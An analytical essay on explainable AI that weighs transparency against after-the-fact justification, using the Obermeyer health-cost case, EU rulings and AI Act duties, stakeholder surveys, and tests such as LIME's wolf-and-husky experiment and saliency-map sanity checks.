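This is hard to reconcile with the case of the bribed judge. An improper process is normally enough reason to review a decision, even if the decision turns out to have been right. Evidence of an improper process can also help an applicant. Sam can't show that the bank's standards are inconsistent because he doesn't have other applicants' files, but a lawyer could use a letter that mentions his postcode. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* separates two aims that get mixed up here. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output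 as correct, while an accountable one lets people allocate blame when the output turns out to be wrong. A good justification helps make a system trustworthy, but allocating blame requires some knowledge of what happened.

The remaining issue is trust. On many philosophical accounts, only a moral agent can be trustworthy, which rules out AI systems however transparent they are. On other accounts, trustworthiness is just reliability, and Muralidharan and Savulescu say that transparency doesn't increase reliability. They argue that justification can, because any defence of a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a mistake in reasoning, which an expert may spot. A doctor who has followed the justification can also take responsibility for the decision, much as a good mechanic refunds a failed repair.

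Sam's case is a problem here too. The statement that 680 falls short of 720 contains no false fact or bad inference, and close cases usually have a decent argument on either side.

Babic and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that understanding a program is not sufficient for trusting it. A simple, open program allocates donated organs by sensible criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learns this will trust the program less. Their conclusion is true, but the example seems to support transparency, because people ought to trust this program less, and they found out why by seeing how it works. A justification of one patient's place in the queue could cite age and medical need without mentioning the car.

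### When the justification is bogus

Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss the objection that after-the-fact arguments serve no real purpose. Suppose program A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while program B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. When they disagree, it seems obvious that one should follow A, whatever argument B supplies.

They answer that it depends on the argument. A is wrong in one case out of a hundred, and if B's argument gives decisive evidence that this is one of those cases, the 99% figure no longer applies. This seems right, because an argument can be sound regardless of who produced it or when. A proof, for example, is still valid if its author first reached the result by a lucky guess.

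It is harder to deal with the 20 cases in 100 where B is wrong and produces an argument anyway. People are not perfect reasoners, and some of them will believe it. Muralidharan and Savulescu make three replies:

- Whether people can recognise a good justification is a separate question from whether it is one.
- Justification doesn't replace reliability, and a more reliable system will produce fewer bogus arguments.
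- However bad people are at finding errors in an argument, they are worse at constructing a sound one from nothing, which is why peer review exists.

The reply about separate questions is philosophically fair, but making it concedes the practical point. How much the arguments help depends on how often readers catch the bad ones. For example, if a doctor reviews 100 of B's answers, 80 of them good, and wrongly rejects one in ten of the good ones, the doctor keeps 72 good answers.

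| Share of the 20 wrong answers that the doctor catches | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 5 | 5 in 77, or 6% |
| One quarter | 15 | 15 in 87, or 17% |

B is much safer than its 20% error rate suggests if the reader is good at judging arguments, but otherwise the arguments do little except make the remaining errors look well supported. The comparison with peer review doesn't show which kind of reader a typical doctor is, and there is experimental evidence that persuasive explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

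### The developer's problem

Muralidharan and Savulescu's paper discusses doctors, patients, bankers and borrowers, but never a developer who has to predict how a system will fail on new inputs. It comes closest in the example of Shyam's bank, with a hypothetical Indian applicant who has a score of 705. The model would reject the applicant, but the banker would notice that the stated threshold is 700 and issue the loan.

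A developer would want to correct the 710 before that applicant arrived. Neither the justifications nor the past decisions would help, because the justifications all cite 700 and the past decisions all happen to fit a threshold of 700. The developer could find the 710 only by reading it in the model or by testing the model on an invented applicant with a score between 700 and 710. The algorithm's real criteria therefore matter a great deal to the person who maintains it, even though the example was meant to show that they don't matter.

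Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* mentions a medical case with the same structure, in which a system finds a link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. The likely cause is that hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. As long as they continue to do so, the system's prediction is accurate, and testing it on similar patients will reveal no problem. A second model used to justify a low-risk rating could probably give a sensible reason, such as the patient's youth. But the system becomes dangerous if a hospital uses the rating to decide who can have less treatment. A developer who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can foresee this danger.

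Muralidharan and Savulescu might reply that developers should just test more. Much debugging works that way, but it helps to know where to look. Zerilli describes a network that classifies offenders' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs. Even if each input could take only two values, there would be about 10²⁴ combinations to test.

So even if their argument succeeds for all four goals, it doesn't support the claim that every reason for transparency is really a reason for justification. The omission also weakens the case for end users, who rely on developers to make the system reliable. If transparency helps developers do that, then a doctor who reads only justifications still benefits from it. Whether transparency does help developers needs to be tested by experiment.

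Others who favour justification make more allowance for developers' needs. Zerilli writes that preventing malfunctions and improving performance require deeper explanations than those he recommends for decision subjects. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel at which Babic spoke, grants that technical accounts may benefit developers. It suggests that doctors and patients often want to know instead that the model has been adequately tested and behaves reliably.

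### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Muralidharan and Savulescu support their point about proxies with a real case, which Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019. A health-care system allocated resources among its patients using an algorithm that predicted each patient's medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The algorithm predicted spending accurately and without bias. But at any given level of spending, black patients had a much higher burden of disease than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need.

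As Muralidharan and Savulescu read the case, transparency showed how the algorithm calculated expected spending but could not show whether the allocation was right. If resources should go to the sickest patients, the allocation was wrong. If they should go to the patients who will benefit most, it is relevant that black patients use less care at the same level of illness, even when insured, and expected spending might even be a good proxy for benefit.

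They are right that details about the algorithm alone cannot determine which of these standards to use. But finding the fault required several kinds of knowledge.

| What somebody had to establish | What it took |
|---|---|
| The score is a prediction of spending | Knowledge of how the system works |
| At equal scores, black patients are sicker | Scores set beside medical records |
| Help should go to those with the greatest need | A standard of what is right |

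An investigator without the standard would have a statistical pattern but no grounds for calling it a fault. An investigator who had the records and the standard, but didn't know that the score predicts spending, could show that something was wrong but would have little idea what. They might suspect missing data on black patients or a badly chosen weight. A developer working from that guess might collect more data and retrain the model, which would predict spending even better without helping sick patients.

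Seeing the problem here required an unusual kind of knowledge about the mechanism, namely which quantity the model learned to predict rather than its individual weights. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that facts like this belong in an explanation of an output. When a hiring algorithm rejects a candidate, the explanation includes the training data and the learning process as well as the features on the candidate's CV, and most explainable AI methods cover only part of that. A feature attribution for one of the hospital's patients might have listed age and past treatment without revealing that the score predicted bills.

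A good justification could have helped some of these patients. If the second model had output reasons why a very sick woman needed no extra care, her doctor might well have objected. But the doctor would have been correcting the model's mistakes one patient at a time, with no reason to connect them.

### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose a kind of disclosure that would have suited the hospital's algorithm better. They are thinking of society, or a regulator acting for it, judging a system as a whole. Their proposal is that its makers publish three things:

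1. the goal of the system, and why and for whom it is valuable
2. the measurable quantity into which the makers translated that goal
3. the tests and data that show how far the system achieves it

Under this scheme, the hospital's algorithm would have had "medical need" on the first line and "expected spending" on the second. A reader with no training in machine learning could have asked whether the two are the same.

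Loi and colleagues criticise explanations that tell people which of their features would have had to differ for the decision to change. Such explanations rest on the assumption that those features are a proper basis for the decision. They can also mislead people about discrimination. They will never show race when a model uses a postcode as a proxy for it, and they will make a model that uses race to equalise its error rates look prejudiced. The properties that matter, such as how errors fall on different groups, can be seen only over many decisions.

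Their theory of justification is also about whole systems. They regard every decision based on a model as justified if the model pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and people use it consistently, even when the prediction behind the decision is mistaken. This won't console someone the lender refused by mistake. Muralidharan and Savulescu complain that it doesn't help Susan either. She can see from the published record that the system is usually right. But she has checked her own reasoning about Dave and found nothing wrong with it, and the record doesn't show what she missed.

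They say much the same about the philosopher Juan Durán, who holds that reliability alone is enough to justify believing an output. People often trust things on this basis. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which millions of people take although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because drug trials and regulators support its use. Muralidharan and Savulescu counter with a parole hearing at which the only evidence is that a psychiatrist is extremely reliable at predicting who will reoffend. A prisoner kept in jail on that basis would want to hear how she could still be a danger. The asthma case also challenges Durán's view, because the reliability that testers measured under one treatment policy may disappear under another.

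### Reasons that have to match the system

Baum and colleagues (2022) most directly oppose Justifiable AI. They also want a second model that produces reasons, but these should be the reasons that would have motivated a person who based the decision on the same considerations as the system. The user then judges the reasons and rejects the decision if they aren't good. Schmidt and colleagues (2025) add that someone who doesn't know how the system reached its answer may hold a belief that is true and justified but unsafe, and therefore not knowledge.

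Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that users often can't tell what the good reasons are and that reliable systems use proxies, so anyone who follows this rule will reject many correct answers. Dave, for example, would end up with chemotherapy. Their objection is valid against automatically rejecting a decision when its reasons look wrong, but not against reviewing the decision, which would have taken Dave and Susan one more conversation.

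Zerilli's position is similar to Muralidharan and Savulescu's, but distinct from it. He argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often sufficient for judging whether an automated decision is justified, even if it doesn't describe the network's internal processing. He borrows from Daniel Dennett the idea that people can treat a chess computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, which predicts its moves rather well without describing its circuits. People explain their own decisions in the same way. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, and scans of the councillors' brains wouldn't help them. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of machines than of people.

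His explanations must be brief and must let people predict what the system will do. A parole risk tool, for instance, might follow the rule that offenders above a certain age with sufficiently serious offences are high-risk. Someone who knows the rule can predict how the tool will classify an 18-year-old first offender. If the tool's "beliefs" include a link between Hispanic heritage and crime, a prisoner has grounds to contest the score.

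Zerilli's standard depends mostly on whether an explanation predicts the system's decisions. A letter telling a rejected applicant "Your debt is high" is brief and gives a reason, but it fails the standard if the lender would have rejected the same applicant without the debt. Zerilli does accept explanations that describe the mechanism somewhat inaccurately. If a tool uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race, he thinks an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, provided that it predicted the scores. A developer who had to fix the tool would want to know whether it used race itself or the factors that correlate with it.

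*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, observes that a developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. It proposes a record that gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case, rather than a single better explanation or a separate one for each audience. The answers all come from the same decision, and any divergence between them is left visible. The paper calls this property hospitality.

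For the refused loan, such a record might show that the postcode caused the refusal and that the applicant's debt offers only a weak justification for it. Seeing both would be more useful than seeing either alone, because the mismatch should worry the lender. The proposal therefore includes justification alongside transparency rather than as a replacement for it.

### What the EU's highest court required

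Which kind of reason people ought to get is a legal question in the European Union as well as a philosophical one. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce the finding, asked what the company must do in practice.

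The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate for the company to say how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The German data protection site datenschutz notizen quotes a passage of the judgment that also contains the words "actually applied".

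A justification detached from the procedure would not satisfy this requirement. The toy lender's letter about debt would fail because it leaves out the postcode. Justifiable AI has the same defect by design, since nothing ties the second model's argument to the first model's computation. The lender couldn't comply by sending the applicant its formula either. It could probably comply by telling them that the postcode led to the refusal and that a postcode risk below 0.1 would have led to approval. That is close to what Zerilli asks for. Such an explanation must be faithful about which data mattered, but it doesn't have to give a complete trace.

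The Court also connected the explanation to the customer's ability to challenge the decision, a connection that Muralidharan and Savulescu deny. They could fairly answer that a legal duty doesn't show what is ethically best, and that they assume a human makes the final decision.

Companies often say the details are trade secrets. When a company does this, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

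### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties of explaining an AI system between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank. Both sets of duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
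| Who must give information | The provider | The deployer |
| Who receives it | The deployer | A person whom the decision seriously affects |
| What it covers | The system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and how to interpret its output | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision |

Article 13 uses the term transparency, but much of what it requires is general information about a system. A bank would learn how accurate a model is for different groups, but it would receive information relevant to explaining an output only where the system can supply it. Article 86 concerns a single decision about one person, including a decision a human makes with the system's help. It seems to require both transparency and justification. Explaining the system's role means describing what happened. The main elements of the decision could include the banker's own reasons,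 and an argument from Justifiable AI might supply those if the banker really relied on it, but it could not explain the system's role.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, it postponed the duties in the first three sections of Chapter III. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Article 13 is in the second section, so no provider has to comply with it yet.

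Article 86 is outside Chapter III. Under the amended *Article 113*, every provision not on the list of exceptions has applied since 2 August 2026, and that appears to include Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it is doubtful whether someone refused a loan in December 2026 could rely on it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from before the amendment, describes the deployer as building its explanation from the information that the provider supplies under Article 13. If the applicant can rely on Article 86, the bank may have to explain its decision even though Article 13 does not require the provider to supply that information until December 2027.

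The GDPR duty in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't depend on any of these dates. It could still change, because the European Commission has proposed a second regulation that would amend the GDPR. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal.

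## What developers and users say in surveys and interviews

In practice, the usual reader of an explanation has been an engineer, though the law may require a lender to explain a refusal to the applicant. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who used explanations of individual outputs, and for what. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations had used them.

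### Explanations that stay with the engineers

The data scientists who didn't use explanation methods mainly wanted help with debugging, such as learning why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One wondered whether 5 features might do as well as 60. Some also wanted explanations for customers. One company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed something to tell customers who complained.

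In organisations that had adopted explanation methods, engineers were again the main people using them, and they did so to check a model before release. One company was developing software to read drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so such a model can do well in tests without using the cheeks. A justification that cited the cheeks would have hidden this mistake from the engineers.

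Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations. Engineers were the audience for five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators for one each. The loan officers and moderators were end users, but none of the eight uses had the people the decisions were about as its audience.

Organisations faced several obstacles to showing explanations more widely. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and when it finished, it often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data.

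Explanations also often conflicted with experts' judgement, which organisations generally treated as the truth. One firm that worked on credit models had risk analysts check that a model used the same features a person would, and found that LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition. LIME's random sampling can also produce different scores for the same case, which is a separate reason to distrust it. But agreement with an expert shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. If a feature attribution gives a postcode surprising weight, either the attribution is wrong or the model has learned something odd, and a firm that throws out odd-looking explanations won't find out which. Engineers can learn more from the disagreement because they can investigate it.

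These organisations were probably not typical. Most of those already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were likely to care more about the subject than other companies did. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with the data scientists who had no explanations.

### What has changed since

Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reached the same conclusion about audiences after a one-day workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One participant said data scientists knew about explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them. Another doubted whether a post-hoc explanation reliably reflects how the model works.

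More recent evidence suggests that the intended audience has widened. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Asked whom the explanations were for, with more than one answer allowed, 62% named machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% experts in other fields and 29% non-experts. About half gave debugging as a goal, and slightly more gave enhancing trust. Non-experts may never have seen the explanations intended for them, though, and 44% of respondents reported difficulty in understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

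People still usually check explanations against experts' opinions. In the same survey, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 15% had not checked them but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. Three quarters nevertheless said that the methods had helped them at least moderately. That figure calls for some caution because 71% of respondents were academics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

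Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, found much less use of these methods in the news business. They interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the systems that recommend articles to readers. No organisation reported using an explanation algorithm for any purpose. Engineers debugged mostly by hand, for example by picking a few readers and checking what the model recommended to them. One product manager was unsure what the engineers used, but thought they "probably use everything".

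Three of the nine had built internal dashboards to show editors what the recommender was doing. At one organisation, the system linked an article about arson at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate. They could judge this from the two headlines, but an engineer who wants to prevent similar pairings has to know that the system matches articles by how similar their content is.

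Several interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations at all. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had got in touch during the recommender's first year. This is weak evidence, since readers who don't know that an algorithm chose their articles are unlikely to write in about it. Another interviewee said that newsrooms told readers nothing because they feared complaints. Kareem and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, and a poor article recommendation harms a reader far less than a refused loan harms an applicant, so their findings may not carry over to banks or hospitals. The findings support Bhatt's conclusion that explanations are mostly used inside organizations, but they also show that developers do plenty of debugging without any of the tools researchers have built for it.

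### A survey of end users, builders and policymakers

These studies asked developers what users want. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked both developers and users similar questions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people about generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). The respondents were 250 end users, 94 "builders", including product managers as well as technical developers, and 56 people who work on AI policy.

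Respondents picked the two things that mattered most to them from a list of six. In all three groups, the most common choices were trusting that an output is true and protecting personal data. End users chose trusting the output significantly more often than builders did, while builders were more likely to choose understanding how the system works. This fits the idea that developers want to understand how a system works and users want good answers, but the difference is one of degree, since builders also chose trusting the output more often than understanding the system.

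The survey then covered 13 "transparency features", using the word in its broad sense of disclosure. Six are things a user might meet while using a system:

- labels saying that AI produced the output
- plain-language explanations
- confidence indicators
- statements of what the system should not be used for
- source citations
- the hidden instructions given to the model

The other seven concern how a company runs its systems. They include information about training data, independent audits, privacy policies and ways to report a harmful answer.

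For each feature, respondents rated its importance from 1 to 5 and said whether a tool they used had it. Smith and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, leaving out those who didn't know, to get the gap between importance and availability. For example, if a feature has an average rating of 4.2, which converts to 80, and half of those who answered yes or no said their tool had it, the gap is 80 − 50 = 30.

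| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap, main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, note to a figure | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice meets their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |

The mean gap for end users is about twice the gap for builders by the figures in the paper's main text, and about 1.8 times by the slightly different figures in the note. Nearly all of the difference comes from availability, because the groups rated importance almost equally.

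The size of a gap is hard to interpret because it subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating. If everybody rated a feature 4 and three quarters had it, the gap would be zero even though a quarter lacked something they considered important. Leaving out the "don't know" answers also matters for some features. Of the 400 respondents, 121 didn't know whether independent audits were available, compared with 10 to 35 for the features users encounter directly. The question about needs avoids these problems, and the answers to it support the same conclusion.

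Smith and colleagues see the pattern as a sign of power, because builders have more influence over what gets built. They also partly accept another explanation, that builders know where to look. For instance, 73% of builders but 29% of end users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which companies describe a system's abilities and risks. The two groups may also have been thinking of different tools.

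About two thirds of the respondents were under 35, and two thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. Most of the sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 people came through the researchers' professional networks. The main text and an appendix are inconsistent about which source supplied most of the builders. If most came through the networks, some of the difference between builders and end users could reflect who the researchers know.

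### Builders of multi-agent systems

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what builders think each audience needs. It draws on interviews with 13 people at one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as product management and design. Each had built a multi-agent system, in which several language models divide up a task and exchange messages, and used it in their own work.

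When a multi-agent system goes wrong, the fault may lie in one agent or in what one agent passed to another. One developer wanted to see what an agent knew at each moment, because that was where "some corruption could happen". Another wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked and why, and the order in which they had interacted. Such a log would be much like MYCIN's history tree, which let a developer trace a wrong conclusion to one rule. It would provide transparency in the strict sense, provided that it recorded what the agents did and not just what they wrote about it.

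For end users, participants suggested less detail:

- a short summary of what the system is for and how well it works
- a plain statement of what it can't do
- a picture of the agents' conversation, as a group chat or a flow diagram
- a confidence estimate, perhaps with a setting to hide doubtful replies

Naik and colleagues write that some participants considered transparency "premature" for end users but essential for the people building the systems. Of the three participants they name, the first said it was too early for users and wanted developers to see the inner workings. The second thought users needed summaries, and the third wanted step-by-step traces for both developers and users. The view they report therefore looks more like one participant's firm opinion than a shared one.

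The "catch-22" in the title came from another participant, who considered transparency paramount for trust and for making these systems part of a business. But people deciding whether to adopt a system first want proof that it works, and care about how it works only once they depend on it. A team that builds what adopters ask for may therefore leave out the logs that everybody will want after the first serious failure.

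Nobody in this study was purely an end user. Its account of users' needs comes from the beliefs of 13 builders at one company, and builders who can read the logs themselves may easily underestimate how much others would understand from them.

### What the users' wishes amount to

People who ask for "transparency" often want something else. The table sorts the main requests by the goal each one serves.

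| Request | What it can tell somebody | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Log of a system's actions | What the system did | Transparency |
| The model's hidden instructions | One influence on the output | Transparency, in part |
| Reasons for an output | How it arose, or why it is good | Either, depending on the reasons |
| Sources | Where to check the answer | Neither, though close to justification |
| Confidence score | How likely the answer is to be right | Neither |
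| Privacy information | What the company does with personal data | Neither |

The request for reasons is hard to classify because of how researchers worded it. In one scenario, all 400 people in Smith and colleagues' survey imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is and chose the three most useful kinds of extra information. 74% chose an explanation, more than any other kind. According to the sample explanation, the chatbot had reviewed several sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus, and its data might be out of date. Reviewing sources is a claim about the process, scientific consensus is a reason to believe the answer, and the warning about the data is neither. Respondents who chose the explanation may have wanted any of the three. The survey didn't offer a justification by itself, so it doesn't show whether users would accept one in place of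 transparency, as Muralidharan and Savulescu think they should.

Sources came second, with 64%, but rose to first, with 74%, when the 250 end users considered a medical question about a long headache. A focus group member wanted sources to "make sure that the information is accurate". A source can help users build their own justification even if the system never consulted it, but users may take it as evidence of how the system reached its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One felt that a link made it seem that the system had done research before answering, but had also followed links to websites that didn't exist.

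Confidence scores are also popular, with the largest gap for end users in Smith's survey, at 55 points. But Warren and colleagues found that people disagree about what a score means. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that", a reading that encourages overreliance. The interviewees were all between 16 and 29, so older users may have other misunderstandings.

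Some people want no explanation, or want a different kind. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The professionals were as interested in how a system fails and misleads as in how it works, and they wanted access to engineers they trusted. End users in Smith's survey were also more interested in failure when the stakes were higher. For the question about the pole, 12% chose a statement of the system's limits, compared with 44% for the question about the headache.

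### What people can't say they need

People's answers about what they want depend a good deal on the question. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who built, managed or used language models at ten private organisations. They asked open questions and counted the topics participants raised. About half of the participants mentioned the decisions behind a model's design, and 47% mentioned the system's rationale for an output. Only 2% mentioned a confidence score for each output. People readily agree that something on a list is important, and they forget things that nobody mentions. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show that hardly anyone wants confidence scores, nor does Smith's survey show that everybody in it wanted one before being asked.

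People's reported habits may differ from what they say they want, too. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a medical question. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking the matter up elsewhere was the most common. Perhaps people want to see a score without having to ask, or don't trust a chatbot to rate itself. These habits are also self-reported, and one of the interviewees admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush.

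Researchers also need experiments, not just surveys and interviews, to find out whether giving people the explanations they say they want would do any good. None of these studies asked people to choose between a faithful explanation and a merely convincing one. Most people would presumably choose the faithful one, but they would have to rely on someone else to tell them which one it was.

Balayn and colleagues conclude that perceived needs alone can't determine what companies should have to disclose. Some of the organisations deploying AI in their study didn't know what harms it might cause, so they couldn't ask about them. Similarly, the refused loan applicant can't ask about the postcode because they don't know about it. None of these studies set out to interview people who had been refused something by a system.

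## Tests of whether explanations help developers find faults

Developers can't report faults they have missed, so surveys of developers, too, leave those faults out. The builders whom Smith and colleagues surveyed were far more satisfied with the information they had than end users were, but a satisfied builder may still release a faulty model. To avoid this problem, researchers plant faults in models and test whether people or programs find them.

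### Good test scores for bad reasons

Developers usually evaluate a model by setting some data aside, training on the rest, and counting how often the model is right on the held-out examples. The held-out data normally comes from the same source as the training data and has the same quirks. A model that has learned a quirk will therefore score well until it is tested on data without that quirk.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using messages from internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages, 819 on each subject, the classifier's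 accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer choosing between the two versions by their held-out scores would have released the one that did worse on the web pages.

Justifying the classifier's answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because most of the answers were correct and a program that searched for good reasons could usually have quoted something the writer said about God.

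### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, the feature attribution tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did reveal it. LIME never looks inside the model and only needs to be able to run it. To explain one prediction, it goes through these steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a post or patches of an image.
2. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing. In an image, the missing patches turn grey.
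3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. It fits a formula that adds up one score for each part, using only a small number of parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *f* is the model, *z* is one of the altered copies, and *z′* lists the parts that copy still contains. The squared term measures how far the formula's output is from the model's. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than K parts, which rules those formulas out.

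Take a post with only two words, "Posting" and "God", and suppose the model gives these probabilities that it is about atheism.

| Words left in the copy | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.95 |
| "God" only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

The formula 0.25 + 0.70 × "Posting" − 0.05 × "God" fits all four rows exactly. LIME would report scores of 0.70 for "Posting" and −0.05 for "God", and a developer would see at once that something was wrong. A formula rarely fits a real model this well, so LIME uses the weights to make the formula most accurate for copies that resemble the original.

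To check that the scores were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on simple models that used at most ten words for any one text. They knew which words each model used, and LIME found more than 90% of them. They also describe cases where LIME can't work. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. If a model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar inputs, no simple formula will describe it, although LIME can measure how badly its formula fits.

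### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test of LIME uses the wolf and husky classifier that Weller mentions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it a bad classifier by training it on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the image had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

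The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Each saw ten predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

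| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row matters more to developers. If they only distrust a model, all they can do is discard it, but if they know it relies on snow, they can collect training photographs of wolves on grass.

The experiment was quite an easy test, though. Most of the students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, because they had seen the two mistakes. No comparison group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Every student saw a bad model, so the results don't show whether explanations would also have made people distrust a good one.

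In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning repaired the religion classifier. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website looked at explanations of ten posts, chosen by one of two methods, and marked words that they thought the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. Each chain of workers spent just under 11 minutes and, with the better selection method, deleted about 200 words. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The experiment had no group working without explanations, but it does show people both finding a fault and repairing it.

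### Maps that ignore the model

Developers often display feature attributions for images as heatmaps, also called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change a great deal.

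Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output, passed the test because they changed when the network was randomized, as did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards the negative parts of the gradient as it passes back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

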